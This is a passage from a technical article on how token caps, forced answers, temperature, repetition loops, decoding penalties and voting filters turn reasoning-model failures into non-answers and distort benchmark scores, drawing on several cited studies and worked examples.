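|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, thinking off | 84.5% | 0.8% | 14.8% | 5% |
| MATH-500, thinking on | 95.7% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 11% |
| AIME, thinking off | 19.4% | 6.0% | 74.6% | 7% |
| AIME, thinking on | 72.2% | 7.8% | 20.0% | 28% |

On AIME, thinking raised the non-answer rate by less than two percentage points, but non-answers' share of failures quadrupled, mostly because the model got far more problems right and so gave fewer wrong answers. Reporting only the last column would make truncation look like a much bigger problem than before. The cap does matter more for the thinking model in one respect. If that model had finished every response and been right on even half of the missing ones, its accuracy would have been about 76%.

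Average response length does not always predict how often a model will reach the token cap. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 9,458 tokens with thinking on and 1,922 with it off. But only 0.2% of the thinking responses reached the 32,768-token cap, compared with 2.3% of the non-thinking responses. That 2.3% would account for roughly 40% of all the tokens the model produced with thinking off. These responses are 17 times the non-thinking average, so they are unlikely to be ordinary working on slightly harder questions. Loops are a plausible cause, and a higher cap would not fix them.

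Althoubi also measured how closely response length is related to correctness. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen right response was shorter than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, it was shorter 52% to 80% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the relationship, because responses that reach the cap without an answer are the longest and count as wrong. Even so, a cap should remove a larger share of the wrong responses than of the right ones, especially on open-ended mathematics. If the model gets most problems right, the cap can still remove a greater number of right responses than wrong ones. On MATH-500, the 2,048-token cap lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 33 percentage points, although only 8% of its responses had been wrong or unfinished with the higher cap.

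Medical questions show a similar pattern. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks with a cap of 32K tokens. Most models reached the cap in no more than 1% of responses, but Mirothinker 1.5 30B reached it in 13% and DASD 30B-A3B in 8%. If an evaluator counts those responses as wrong, Mirothinker's error rate could include many questions it never answered.

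The models in that study generally wrote more on questions they got wrong. Warner and colleagues think harder questions lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes, which fits the length model. They argue that the pattern doesn't mean long reasoning causes errors, because OpenAI's gpt-oss models became more accurate when set to a higher reasoning effort. Mirothinker 1.5 30B and GLM-4.5 Air gave especially many very long wrong responses, and both were among the few models that reached the cap in more than 1% of cases. At least some of their long "wrong answers" may therefore be truncated responses.

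Models of similar ability can use very different numbers of tokens. On the benchmarks with answers that software can check, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged fewer than 500 tokens per question, while GLM 4.7 averaged about 2,700 and did almost as well as GPT-5.2. A cap of 2,000 tokens would have truncated far more answers from GLM 4.7 than from the GPT models, and a reader might have mistaken the resulting gap in scores for a difference in medical knowledge.

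### Forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning

An evaluator could try to avoid truncations by stopping the reasoning trace at the cap and making the model answer immediately. This produces a gradable answer for every question, so coverage rises to 100%. But these forced answers don't show what the model would have said if it had finished reasoning.

If $q$ is the question, $z$ the part of the trace before the cut and $r$ the reasoning that would have followed, the two answers come from different distributions:

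$$p_{\text{forced}}(a) = p(a \mid q, z) \qquad p_{\text{full}}(a) = \sum_r p(r \mid q, z)\; p(a \mid q, z, r)$$

The forced answer is based only on the working so far, so it can differ from the answer the model would have reached by finishing. In the TNT example, a trace might stop after "Toluene has eight hydrogens, and each nitro group". If the model then had to give a number, it might well output 8, the most recent number in its working. With another sentence, it would subtract three and output 5.

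Cutting a trace early can also raise a model's score, if the model reaches the right answer early and later changes it to a wrong one. In Qwen3-4B's trace about the number 49, a cut at any point during the long series of checks would probably have given the same answer as the full trace. The reliability of a forced answer depends on how close the model was to finishing, which an evaluator can't tell from the token cap.

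In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes when models have to reason with too few tokens. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on mathematics problems, first without a token limit and then with limits of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the tokens each model had used. For comparison, the models also answered without written reasoning. The following results are for AIME problems.

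| Model and token budget | No reasoning | Limited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 50% | 53% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 30% | 47% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 10% | 67% | 17% |

With limited reasoning, these two models scored far below what they scored with no reasoning. If part of a reasoning trace gave a proportional part of the benefit, their scores would have fallen between those for no reasoning and full reasoning. Grok 4.1, by contrast, reached 83% accuracy with 10% of its usual tokens and 97% with 70%.

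Su and colleagues hypothesize that incomplete reasoning misleads a model because it has to answer from an inconsistent state, with some quantities defined but not yet worked out. The length model is a simpler explanation. Many of the limited responses may have contained no answer, in which case they would have scored zero however good the reasoning was. A direct answer is short, so it is much less likely to be cut off mid-calculation. The paper reports only how often the final answer was right, so readers can't tell whether the model was misled or cut off. Counts of the responses with no answer would help show which happened.

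Grok may have needed only a small part of its usual reasoning to solve the problems, or it may have been better at adjusting to the budget. Either way, the same percentage cut affected the models very differently, so no standard correction could turn a score from limited reasoning into an estimate of the score with full reasoning.

Under either explanation, neither the 17% nor the 53% is an estimate of how many problems DeepSeek-V3.2 can solve when it finishes its reasoning. To measure that, an evaluator has to rerun the unfinished questions with a higher token limit, and finding a suitable limit is part of designing the evaluation. The experiment also didn't compare the limited and full responses to each problem, so its results don't show how often an early answer would have remained the final answer.

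### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 researchers argued publicly about whether a set of failures showed the limits of a model's reasoning or the limits on the length of its output. Most of the argument was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks stacked on one of them in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

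To move $N$ disks, the player first moves the top $N-1$ to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the $N-1$ disks on top of it. The number of moves therefore follows the rule $M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1$, with $M(1) = 1$, which gives

$$M(N) = 2^N - 1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same. The table assumes that each move takes about ten tokens to write.

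| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to list every move, and checked the lists with a simulator. A solution with a single illegal move counted as a failure. The models did very well with a few disks, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight and was about zero by ten.

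Two further results made the collapse look like a failure of reasoning. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first used more tokens to think, but near the point of collapse they used fewer, although they had plenty left. When the prompt included the algorithm, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning has a limit that a larger token budget doesn't remove.

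*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) attributed the failures to the test. Alex Lawsen wrote this comment with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which he listed as an author. It argued that at the puzzle sizes where the models failed, the full list of moves was too long for their output limits. It also pointed to responses in which a model described the pattern and then said it would stop to avoid making the list too long. The simulator scored these responses the same as a list with an illegal move.

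To test whether models knew the method without requiring a long answer, the comment asked several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They reportedly did so with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, less than a sixtieth of what the full list of moves would need.

However, the comment contained a serious error. Its estimate of the output length grew with the square of the number of moves, as if the model had to write out the list again at every step. That put the limit at about seven or eight disks, close to where the models' accuracy had collapsed. The length of the list is actually proportional to the number of moves, so the 64,000 tokens available to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 would fit a list for up to 12 disks, or up to 11 if the model wrote the list in both its reasoning and its answer. Lawsen later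 said that the comment had started as a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it.

The program test is also limited evidence. It had few trials, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model may be able to recall the program without working it out. A correct program shows that the model knows the method in some form, but not that it could carry out 1,023 moves without losing track of the disks.

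Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made their first mistakes well within the token limit. Their original paper reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make up to about 100 correct moves before its first error, which is around 1,000 tokens into the list at ten tokens a move. A token limit can prevent a model from finishing a 1,023-move solution, but it doesn't explain an illegal move at move 101.

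The sharp collapse could have happened even if the models had the right method. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution with $N$ disks is $p^{2^N-1}$. With $p$ at 99%, that is about 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and practically zero for ten. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, but the calculation shows how a constant, low error rate can produce a collapse when one mistake spoils the whole answer. Under this scoring, accuracy measures reliability over a long task as much as reasoning.

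*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output explanation more directly by having models solve the puzzle in stages, so that they didn't have to write the whole list at once. The researchers also had two models work together. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. Output length was therefore not the only cause of the failures, and at that size it was probably not the main one.

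The same study supported the comment on a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. Shojaee and colleagues had included versions with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and scored the models as failing them. A model that correctly said the six-pair version was impossible would have scored zero. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

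Neither side's explanation covers all of the failures.

| Failure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| No complete list for 13 or more disks | The token limit, since the list doesn't fit |
| The model describes the pattern and says it will stop | The demand for a full list, and the model's choice not to write one |
| An illegal move about 100 moves into a ten-disk puzzle | An error in carrying out the method |
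| Failure at around eight disks when solving in stages | Mostly errors in carrying out the method |
| No solution to River Crossing with six or more pairs | An impossible question |

An accuracy graph shows all five as zeros. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need the stop reason, the position of the first illegal move and a check that each puzzle has a solution. The models in the dispute are now old, and newer ones may solve puzzles with more disks, but each added disk will still roughly double the number of moves, so a full move list will eventually exceed any fixed token cap.

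The drop in thinking tokens near the collapse is harder to attribute to either explanation. Shojaee and colleagues saw it as a sign that the models reduced their reasoning effort on hard problems despite having room to continue. But a model might also shorten its reasoning because the required answer is a list of thousands of moves. The answer format would then have contributed to failures well inside the token limit, and unused tokens would not rule this out.

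## Temperature, greedy decoding and repetition loops

Whether a model gets stuck in a loop, which a higher token cap rarely fixes, depends heavily on the temperature.

Suppose a model reaches a point where it can either restate its last step or go on to the next one. It gives restating a probability of 0.6 and moving on 0.4, and it faces the same choice after every restatement. By the temperature formula, the chance of restating at temperature $T$ is

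$$r(T) = \frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}$$

The chance that the model is still restating after 20 decisions is $r(T)^{20}$.

| Temperature | Chance of restating at each decision | Chance of still looping after 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.004% |

Greedy decoding never leaves this loop because restating is always the more probable option. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would never enter the loop. A small difference in probability can determine whether the model gives an answer.

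Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, which the example leaves out. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave eleven open-weight models the same sentence up to 200 times in a row and recorded the probability of another copy. This probability rose steeply over the first few copies and then, for most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the typical chance of breaking off during the next one, with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, ranged from about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B.

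If the probability of restating in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.99 after a few rounds, the chance of 20 more restatements in a row would be 82% even at temperature 1. A higher temperature therefore helps mainly by making the model more likely to leave the loop early, before that probability rises.

### Loops on competition mathematics

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted loops in nine open-weight reasoning models. They sampled 20 responses to each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a cap of about 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if the same 30-token string appeared in it at least 20 times. The next table gives the greedy decoding results for five of the models under this definition, a looser one and a stricter one.

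| Looping responses, greedy decoding | 10 tokens, 10 times | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89% | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72% | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 4% | 3% |

The looser definition is too loose, because nearly all the extra responses it flagged were false alarms when the researchers read them, such as a calculation that kept using the same expression. The main definition is more robust, although R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rate drops from 37% to 22% under the stricter one, perhaps because the model repeats longer passages, so fewer copies fit under the cap.

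The OpenThinker3 models are "students" of QwQ-32B, meaning that their developers trained them on its responses. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. The 1.5B student looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. All nine models looped less as the temperature rose, but at high temperatures the students still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

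Loops were also more common on hard problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared how often greedy decoding looped on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often solved a problem, began to present the solution, and then endlessly repeated that they were about to give the answer in plain text. They reached that stage more often on easy problems.

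### How a learning error becomes a loop

Pipis and colleagues describe two mechanisms. The first, which they call risk aversion, arises when the next useful step is hard to learn but a step that makes no progress, such as restating a fact, is easy.

Suppose there are $n$ kinds of situation, all equally common, and each calls for a different useful step. The teacher takes the right step with probability $1-p$ and restates something with probability $p$. A student that cannot tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Write $q_0$ for its probability of restating and $q_i$ for its probability of taking useful step $i$. Training then minimises the average loss

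$$-p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

The minimum is at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$ (the paper's Proposition 3.1). The student learns exactly how often to restate but spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the useful steps.

With $n = 10$ and $p = 0.2$, the teacher assigns 80% probability to the right step. The student assigns 8% to the right step, 8% to each of the nine wrong steps, and 20% to restating. Under greedy decoding, the teacher therefore always takes the right step and the student always restates. At a temperature of 0.2, the student still restates about 91% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it restates only 20% of the time, but it will probably take many wrong steps before the right one.

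To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a simple map. The start leads to a junction with five roads, only one of which reaches the goal. In the training examples, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The model did not learn to recognise the right road, so the proposition predicts a probability of 0.14 for each road, less than the 0.3 for going back. Under greedy decoding, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a road at random. On a map with shorter roads, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

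In the second mechanism, the model has learned the task well but makes small errors that persist. The researchers changed the training examples so that all five roads were equally likely and the walk went back to the start only after a dead end. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven, and on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, the most probable road was the same as on the visit before. Greedy decoding kept returning to the same dead ends and reached the goal 44% of the time. At every positive temperature tested, the model succeeded about 99% of the time.

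Traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B on real problems resemble both mechanisms. On one AIME problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, the model kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and had this student model and its teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a key insight into the problem in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. On another problem, the student reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

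A stronger model can also loop when it continues a weaker model's text. When the teacher continued the student's second trace from the point where the student finally got stuck, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations looped too.

### What loops do to an error breakdown

Loops tend to replace answers to hard questions, so low temperature changes both the number of wrong answers and their mix. The next table applies OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping rates to an invented test with 100 hard and 100 easy questions. In this example, the model never loops at a higher temperature and gets 20 hard and 90 easy questions right. Under greedy decoding, it loops on 51 hard questions and 13 easy ones. The example assumes that each answer in a group, right or wrong, is equally likely to be replaced by a loop.

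| | Higher temperature | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 110 | 88 |
| Wrong | 90 | 48 |
| Loops | 0 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 44% |
| Attempted accuracy | 55% | 65% |
| Wrong answers as a share of failures | 100% | 43% |

About two thirds of the loops replace answers that would have been wrong, so attempted accuracy rises, as it does under a tight token cap. However, raising the cap would not recover the answers lost to loops, and accuracy would level off at 44% with almost a third of the questions still unanswered. A plateau in accuracy is therefore a good estimate of forced-answer accuracy only if few non-answers remain.

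### Is competence really unchanged?

Temperature acts on the probabilities after the model has computed them, so it cannot change what the model has learned. The clearest case is the second map experiment, where testing only with greedy decoding would put the model's success rate at 44%, even though it could find the goal almost every time.

But if loops come from errors in learning, a model that loops often may also be a weaker model. In a version of the first map experiment whose training examples included some wrong turns, raising the temperature to 1 removed most of the looping and increased accuracy from near zero to 72%, but the model still hadn't learned which road to take. A perfect learner would have reached almost 100% within the same token budget, and its responses would have averaged 25 tokens, compared with the model's 67.

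If one model loops in 30% of responses at temperature 0 and hardly at all at 0.8, the difference is due to the setting. If two models loop at different rates at the same temperature, some of the difference probably reflects what they have learned, but a model's accuracy at a temperature where it rarely loops is a better guide to how much it has learned than its loop rate. A loop doesn't always mean that the problem was too hard, since the Phi-4 models can loop after they have found the answer.

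### Decoders that may never stop

Repetition was a known problem long before reasoning models. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) brought it to wide attention by showing that low-temperature sampling and beam search (a method that extends several candidate texts at once) can produce generic, repetitive text. The paper also introduced top-p (nucleus) sampling.

A response normally ends when the decoder selects a special end token. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) studied what happens if the decoder never selects it. Under mild conditions, a model always gives the end token at least some small probability $\xi$. If the decoder samples from the full distribution, the chance that a response is still going after $t$ tokens is at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks towards zero.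 When $\xi$ is 0.1%, for example, the chance of reaching 10,000 tokens is at most about 0.005%.

Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling (which keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens) and top-p sampling all discard some tokens at each step. If they discard the end token every time, the response never ends. Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen by constructing a network that always ranks the end token last. The network assigns endless texts a probability of zero, but these decoders can still produce one from it.

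The proof shows only that such a model can exist, so the researchers also tested trained ones. GPT-2, a small early model they had trained further on Wikipedia text, reached the 500-token limit in 38% of greedy continuations. In an older type of network, 12% of greedy continuations reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of any training example. Sampling from the two most probable tokens instead reduced that share to 0.01%.

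One of their remedies always keeps the end token among the candidates, which guarantees that the response ends but doesn't prevent repetition before then. In a reasoning evaluation, a response that ends mid-loop would probably still contain no answer.

Top-p sampling can also make a loop inescapable. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.95 and $p$ is 0.9, that token alone meets the threshold, so the software discards every alternative and the token's probability becomes exactly 1. Chen and Wang call this a lock. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of their repeated passages, depending on the model, were still locked at the end of the test, compared with none without top-p. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p makes locks more common. At a temperature of 0.7, a token needs an original probability of only about 0.82 to cause one.

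A response can also run out of room without a lock. Chen and Wang had models write structured output, such as JSON, tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 with the usual truncation, 59 of 360 responses from Qwen3-4B looped until the limit. Removing the truncation reduced this to 53, and then raising the temperature to 1 as well reduced it to 24. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding numbers were 54, 40 and 0. Temperature mattered more than top-p for these two models.

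The required format also affected how often the models looped. With each model's default settings, 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured responses contained a loop, compared with none of its prose responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 16% for structured responses and 7% for prose.

### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The simplest kind subtracts a number $d$ from a token's score before the software converts the scores into probabilities, which divides the token's odds against unpenalised alternatives by $e^d$. In the first example, the odds of restating are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A penalty of 1 lowers them to about 0.55, so greedy decoding no longer chooses to restate. But once repetition has raised the probability of restating to 0.99, the odds are 99. The same penalty lowers them only to 36, and the model stays in the loop. A penalty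 that grew by 0.5 with each repetition would bring odds of 99 below 1 after ten repetitions.

Chen and Wang's measurements fit this distinction. In ten of the eleven models, a fixed penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the repeated passages locked. A penalty that grew each time a token was used left none locked by the end.

DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is a widely used penalty that grows with the length of the passage being copied. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of that length at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It therefore stays weak in loops of short lines or JSON fields, where loops are most common. Chen and Wang instead propose counting how many times the same continuation has occurred. The middle column below adds up their results for five models writing structured output, and the last column shows results for two models on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K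 and MATH-500.

| Setting | Loops that ran to the limit, out of 1,800 responses | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Default sampling | 319 | baseline |
| DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| DRY and the count penalty | 0 | no lower than with DRY |
| Count penalty alone | 1 | about the same as the baseline |

DRY lowers accuracy because it starts penalising a repeated passage after only a few tokens, and mathematical working has to reuse the same expressions. An evaluator who adds it to stop loops may therefore create new wrong answers and mistake them for the model's own. DRY also cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10% when prompts asked for several exact copies of a text. The count penalty is much safer for mathematics, but on a stricter copying test it recovered only about half of what DRY had lost.

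### Between loops and nonsense

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on long tasks at both ends of the temperature range, using several rules for choosing which tokens the software may sample. One rule, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature rescales all the scores equally, so it does not change which tokens this rule keeps.

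The following results are for six models on problems from AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition, with a cap of 32,000 tokens.

| Accuracy | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p (0.95) | 42.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Top-nσ | 41.2% | 39.6% | 40.2% |

Greedy decoding scored 30.6%, lower than every other setting in the table except top-p at temperature 1.3. On this set and a second one, 50% to 61% of greedy reasoning traces ended in a loop, compared with 3% to 21% for top-nσ. Accuracy was only about ten points lower with greedy decoding, so most of the extra loops were probably on problems the models would have got wrong anyway, as in the invented test above.

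Top-p loses accuracy at high temperatures because most inference software applies the temperature first, which flattens the probabilities, so top-p needs far more tokens to reach its threshold. In a long-writing test, the median number of tokens top-p kept rose from 2 at a temperature of 1 to about 90,000 at a temperature of 2. For agents, this leads to format failures. Roush and colleagues had Qwen3.5 models fix bugs in real software by issuing commands. At a temperature of 1.5, agents using top-p sent an average of 6.6 malformed commands per task, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. At a temperature of 2, the 9B model fixed none of 100 bugs with top-p and 51 with top-nσ. Raising the temperature to prevent loops can therefore replace them with format failures, which are also non-answers.

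The researchers also tried a floor that always keeps at least two candidate tokens, so that the model has an alternative to repeating itself. They tested it on eight models that had to write 16,000 tokens of fiction without being allowed to stop, an artificial task that provokes far more loops than ordinary use. At a temperature of 1, the floor made little difference, because a second candidate with a probability of one in a million is almost never picked. At a temperature of 2, it cut top-nσ's looping rate from 75% to 2% without making the text worse. But for the coding agents at that temperature, it raised the number of malformed commands from 0.06 to 9.6 per task, because a command often has only one correct next token and the floor keeps a wrong one among the candidates.

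### "Death spirals" caused by irrelevant text

The prompt can also trigger such non-answers. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) added distracting material to GSM8K word problems. In the most extreme version, encyclopedia articles, financial documents and news stories followed the question and filled up to 90% of the context window. On average, the models failed to respond to about 30% of these questions, often because of a repetition loop that the paper calls a "death spiral". With milder changes, such as an odd instruction or a few extra details about the problem's story, the rate was about 1% to 2%.

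On the version with irrelevant documents, the accuracy of ten models fell by an average of 56 percentage points. Non-answers can explain at most about 30 of those points, and many of the remaining losses must therefore have been wrong answers. The non-answer rate varied widely between models. It was 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 30% for Mistral-7B.

Chatziveroglou and colleagues ran a small experiment on models that are now old, with 56 questions per condition and usually one response to each. They set the temperature to 0.2, low enough to encourage loops, and capped responses at 2,000 tokens. They did not vary either setting, so their results don't show how many of the missing answers a higher temperature would have recovered. In one published example, a model asked how many apps were on a tablet began reciting facts about a military medal, taken from the added documents. A higher cap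 would have let it recite more, but the text shows no sign that it was working on the question.

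## Search, voting and step limits

Temperature and token caps affect a single response as the model writes it. Evaluators also use methods that compare many possible responses, or that let a model try one approach after another. Researchers call several of these methods "search", although they work differently and tend to produce different kinds of non-answers.

| What happens | What carries it out | Typical non-answer |
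|---|---|---|
| Looking for the most probable complete text | decoding software | an empty response |
| Comparing several responses to one question | the harness | an abstention added by the software |
| Trying options and backtracking within the reasoning | the model | a truncation or loop |
| Acting step by step in a browser or on a computer | an agent | an unfinished run |

### Looking for the most probable text

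Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most probable complete text. Beam search covers more possibilities by keeping several partial texts at once. With a beam width of ten, it extends ten partial texts by every possible next token, then keeps the ten most probable results.

Exact search continues until no other text can be more probable than the best one found. It doesn't have to examine every text, because adding a token never raises a text's probability. Once it has found a complete text with a probability of 0.001, it can discard every partial text whose probability is lower.

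A model's most probable output can be empty. Suppose a translation model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the very start, and gives each token of a good ten-token translation, plus its end token, a probability of 0.5. The good translation then has a probability of $0.5^{11}$, or about 0.0005, half that of the empty one. If the remaining 99.9% of the probability is spread over so many translations that none exceeds 0.001, exact search will return the empty translation every time. Sampling will return it about once in a thousand attempts, and greedy decoding never will.

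In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found this problem in a real model. They translated a standard English–German test set with one model and three decoding methods. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Decoding method | Missed the most probable text | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
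| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

All three rows use the same model, but better search turned more than half of its translations into non-answers. Stahlberg and Byrne used minimum lengths to trace the problem to a general bias towards short translations. Beam search had worked well partly because it failed to find the outputs that the model scored highest.

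These empty responses end naturally, so evaluators can use the stop reason to tell them apart from empty responses caused by hidden reasoning using up the token cap. Evaluators of current chat models mostly sample instead of using beam search, so they are much more likely to see empty responses caused by the token cap.

### Voting and agreement thresholds

In majority voting, the harness runs a question several times and returns the most common answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. Voting can hide non-answers because one usable response is enough to produce a result. If the harness ran each question eight times and each response had an independent 30% chance of truncation, all eight would be truncated on fewer than one question in 10,000 on average. In practice, truncations cluster on hard questions, so voting hides fewer of them than this calculation suggests.

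An agreement threshold has the opposite effect, because the harness returns the most common answer only if enough responses agree and otherwise abstains. All four rows below use the same 500 invented responses, five for each of 100 questions.

| Votes required | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Attempted accuracy | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68% | 100% |
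| 3 of 5 | 64 | 20 | 16 | 76% | 56% |
| 4 of 5 | 55 | 10 | 35 | 85% | 22% |
| 5 of 5 | 40 | 4 | 56 | 91% | 7% |

The model wrote nothing new, so its competence cannot explain any difference between the rows. Requiring three votes is worthwhile for most purposes because it removes 12 wrong answers and only four right ones. Going from four votes to five removes six wrong answers and 15 right ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times the reward for a right one.

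The harness also needs a rule for missing responses. If two of the five responses are truncated and the other three agree, agreement is 60% of all responses but 100% of the usable ones. With an 80% threshold, the harness would record an abstention under the first calculation and an answer under the second.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple filter of this kind on SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two responses were consistent. If they were, the harness kept the first response; otherwise it abstained. The wrong answers and non-answers below are calculated from the published scores.

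| Without → with the filter | Right | Wrong | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The filter removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models, but only a third from Opus 4.5, which was already abstaining on a third of the questions. Accuracy fell for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the filter. When a wrong answer carried a one-point penalty, all four scored higher with the filter, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

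The unfiltered scores are averages over the same two responses that the filter used, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. The filter disproportionately withheld wrong answers. About a third of the Gemini 3 Pro answers it withheld were right, compared with 71% of all that model's responses.

When the prompt told the models never to abstain, the researchers had each model choose the better of its two responses instead of filtering them, and accuracy rose by one or two points for every model. The loss under the filter therefore seems to come from withholding answers rather than from comparing responses.

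### When wrong answers agree

Agreement is useful evidence only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Althoubi measured how often they coincide. If a model gives $n$ wrong responses to a problem, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong responses match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if four of six wrong responses give the answer 12 and the other two give 15, $C$ is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. The next table gives the average $C$ for Qwen3-8B over problems with at least two wrong responses.

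| Chance that two wrong responses match | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 14% | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% | 77% |

Turning on thinking raised this chance in all ten comparisons, which covered two sizes of Qwen3 and five benchmarks. Thinking also changes which problems a model gets wrong, but the pattern remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without thinking.

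These rates indicate how well a two-response filter would work. When both responses are wrong, the filter catches the mistake only if their answers differ. With thinking on, it would catch about 74% of such pairs on AIME but only 23% on GPQA-Diamond. This is partly because GPQA-Diamond has only three wrong options per question, whereas a wrong AIME answer can be almost any whole number up to 999.

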